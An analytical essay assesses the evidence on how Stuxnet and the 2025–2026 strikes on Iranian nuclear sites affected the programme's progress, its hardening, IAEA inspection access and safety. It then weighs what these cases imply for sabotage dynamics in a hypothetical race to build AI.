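*A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges. If all 9,000 would otherwise have been running, losing a ninth of them for a year would have reduced output by about six weeks' worth. The actual reduction could be smaller, because Iran replaced the broken machines, or larger, because the plant performed poorly for an extended period.

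According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This growth shows that Stuxnet did not cripple Iran's enrichment programme, but it could have slowed it briefly, since a stockpile keeps growing even when production falls and a five-year average can include several bad months. Cato quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who concluded that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment.

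In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) is more skeptical, calling the evidence of any impact circumstantial and inconclusive. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka concedes that growth might have been faster without the worm but sees no setback in the period. Lindsay and Barzashka disagree about whether there was a short delay, but neither finds a lasting one.

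Barzashka also argues that the worm left Iran better off. It exposed weaknesses, and Iran then protected its plants more carefully, which made a second cyberattack harder. Because the rest of the world believed that the programme had been badly damaged, Iran could make progress with less attention. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that air strikes can create the same false sense of security.

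*Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013) reports that both the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment rose after the worm was discovered in 2010. Iran had been expanding its programme before the attack too, so the rise does not show that sabotage made it rush. The dispute over the worm's effect is about output and has produced no evidence on accidents or precautions. Oversight did continue, and Barzashka could make these comparisons only because the IAEA was still collecting data on the programme.

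### Iran moves underground

Iran responded more visibly to physical attacks. In July 2020 a fire, probably due to sabotage, broke out in a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the head of Iran's nuclear programme then announced a larger replacement "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". Construction began that year at a site now known as Pickaxe Mountain.

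In June 2021 drones struck a centrifuge factory at Karaj. Iran repaired the factory but moved some of the manufacturing to Isfahan, as Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso describe in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. Iran also put a cage around one building at Isfahan to keep drones out, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026). The cage did not stop heavier weapons, and the building was in ruins in January 2026.

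Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Five months after the attacks, Albright and colleagues judged from satellite images that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges in significant amounts.

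Iran had done little to repair Natanz or Fordow, its other main enrichment site, but it had worked to protect what was left. It scattered at least 19 cooling units around the Natanz complex, probably so that one strike could not destroy them all. At Isfahan it built barriers up to about four meters thick, apparently to stop a cruise missile from flying straight into a tunnel.

Some sites linked to weapons design recovered faster. Iran had almost finished rebuilding one, Taleghan 2, which an attack had destroyed in autumn 2024. The new building holds a large chamber that could be for tests with high explosives. Iran also cleared debris from at least three other such sites, either to rebuild them or to remove evidence.

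The main enrichment sites still showed little movement in July 2026, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026), so the visible delay had lasted more than a year. The delay does not necessarily show restraint, because much of the equipment Iran needs comes from abroad and sanctions make it hard to import. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, so Iran also had reason to expect that they would bomb anything it repaired in the open. And if Iran had quietly moved the work elsewhere, the old sites would look just as idle from above.

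It is less clear whether the 2025 strikes hastened work at Pickaxe Mountain. CSIS compared images from the end of June and the end of September 2025 and concluded, partly from the presence of a new security wall, that Iran had stepped up construction. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, saw no acceleration by September. In a later assessment, they added that Iran had started the wall before the war, so it is weak evidence that Iran was reacting to the strikes.

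The evidence for a surge in 2026 is better. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction than at any earlier point in the site's history. The work included raising and hardening the tunnel entrances, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026).

The complex lies up to 100 meters underground in granite, where even the largest American conventional bombs might not destroy it, as Cook explains in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (2026). In late November President Trump said that the United States had not recently seen "any real activity" there. Since December 2025 Iran has also been building at a new site between Natanz and Isfahan, which may be a missile base. The first tunnel was taking shape by April 2026.

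The surge in work at Pickaxe Mountain resembles the hardening response in the two-project model, since Iran put visible effort into tunnels while its enrichment plants stayed in ruins. Satellite images can't show whether Iran diverted any of that effort from safety.

### What inspectors could still see

Apart from enrichment itself, inspection suffered most clearly. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

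The agency also lost track of Iran's most sensitive material. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. By late 2026, they had not checked any of it for about a year and a half.

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
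|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | Declared nuclear facilities, but not centrifuge workshops |
| End of June 2025 | Nothing, because the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors |
| November 2025 | Many undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones |
| March 2026 | Nothing, because of the new attacks |
| June to November 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

Until February 2026, Iran let inspectors into undamaged facilities and kept them out of bombed ones. This suggests the attacks themselves contributed to the refusal, and not just hostility to the IAEA. Iran gave a similar reason in a letter that month, writing that past aggression and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". An inspection could also reveal to Iran's enemies what had survived. But the bombed sites were the ones that had held the enriched uranium, so Iran had more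 to hide there regardless of the attacks.

Other causes also contributed. Iran had stopped applying the IAEA's stricter inspection rules in February 2021 and had since kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing. When Iran ended an agreement to resume inspections that November, its foreign minister blamed a new board resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

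More bombing did not reduce the uncertainty. The agency's next report, after three more months of war, made no major changes to its assessment, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. In a race, a rival that can't tell a programme has halted might also not slow down. Iran's refusal of inspections is evidence against the hope of MAIM's supporters that fear of sabotage will lead states to accept them, although a threat might work differently from an attack that has already happened.

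### Accidents and safety work

The direct evidence on safety mostly concerns damage from the attacks. In June 2025 the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (6)* reported localized releases of radioactive and chemical material inside bombed plants but no sign of higher radiation outside them. The greatest danger to workers inside was uranium hexafluoride, the toxic compound that centrifuges process. Protective equipment could keep the radiation risk manageable.

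An attack on a working reactor could do far more harm. AFP's *IAEA says strikes near Iran nuclear power plant 'must stop'* (2026) reports four attacks on or near the Bushehr power plant by early April 2026, and damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. The IAEA (2026) told its board that in May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, which then needed diesel generators for backup. Sabotage could therefore cause a disaster directly, but in the two-project model it affects only speed.

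Little is known about how people responsible for nuclear safety in Iran responded to the threat. Iran's nuclear regulator sent the IAEA information during the 2025 attacks. When the attacks resumed in 2026, the IAEA's emergency centre could not reach the regulator in the first few days, according to a statement by the IAEA's head (2026). Either broken communications or neglect could explain this.

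Under threat of attack, the Russian atomic energy agency kept its core safety staff at Bushehr, which Russia helps operate, and evacuated most others. AFP's *Almost all Russian staff pulled from Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026) reports that the final rotation took out 108 people and left 20, who were top managers and people responsible for the safety of the equipment. Russian specialists later began to return, according to World Nuclear News's *Rosatom staff begin returning to Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant*. Bushehr produces electricity, though, and nobody there was hurrying to finish a weapon before the next attack.

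No public evidence appears to show whether Iran spent more or less on preventing accidents after the attacks, or whether haste caused any accident at a bombed site. The lack of reported accidents is only mildly reassuring. According to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025), a 48-country monitoring network would have detected a major release from a damaged power reactor. The network would probably miss a small leak in a tunnel, and no inspector has been inside the bombed sites.

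### How far the comparison goes

The exposure argument predicts the greatest rush when finishing the project would deter further attacks, as a bomb might. Iraq did start a weapons programme after Osirak, but Iran had not visibly rushed to rebuild enrichment by late 2026. One possible reason is that Israel and the United States bombed Iran again after eight months, whereas Iraq had about ten years to work in secret before the Gulf War. A government gains little by rebuilding quickly if it expects the next strike to destroy what it rebuilds.

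Two cases can't establish that explanation, because Iraq and Iran also differed in their technology, their enemies and how much they had already built. There are few other cases to add. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys attacks on nuclear facilities and finds them relatively rare.

Attackers also choose their targets. They are more likely to strike a programme they expect to advance quickly, so its later progress may owe more to its earlier momentum than to the attack. They probably also prefer targets they can damage badly, which would make attacks look more effective than they would be against a typical project. These two biases affect different conclusions, so they don't simply cancel out.

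Outsiders' beliefs about a secret programme can also change. They learned the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country lost a war, ten years after the attack on Osirak. Nobody has had similar access to Iran's programme, and the idle ruins at Natanz may be a poor guide to what Iran was doing in 2026.

In most of these cases, the attacker was not racing its target to build a bomb. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iran, and Israel almost certainly had them when it bombed Iraq in 1981. A first bomb is valuable even to a state whose enemies have their own, so neither Iraq nor Iran was about to lose out because a rival finished first. They therefore lacked one of the main reasons that projects in a race skimp on safety. If anything made them hurry, it was the prospect of another attack. The Norwegian case is closer to a race, because the Allies were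 building their own bomb while they attacked Germany's supply of heavy water.

An accident in a bomb programme also threatens far fewer people than the disaster in the race models. It would mostly harm the programme's workers and people living nearby, while the programme's enemies fear that it will succeed. Israel and the United States therefore had little to gain from careful engineering in Iran's programme. Rivals in an AI race would suffer from each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to avoid sabotaging each other's safety work.
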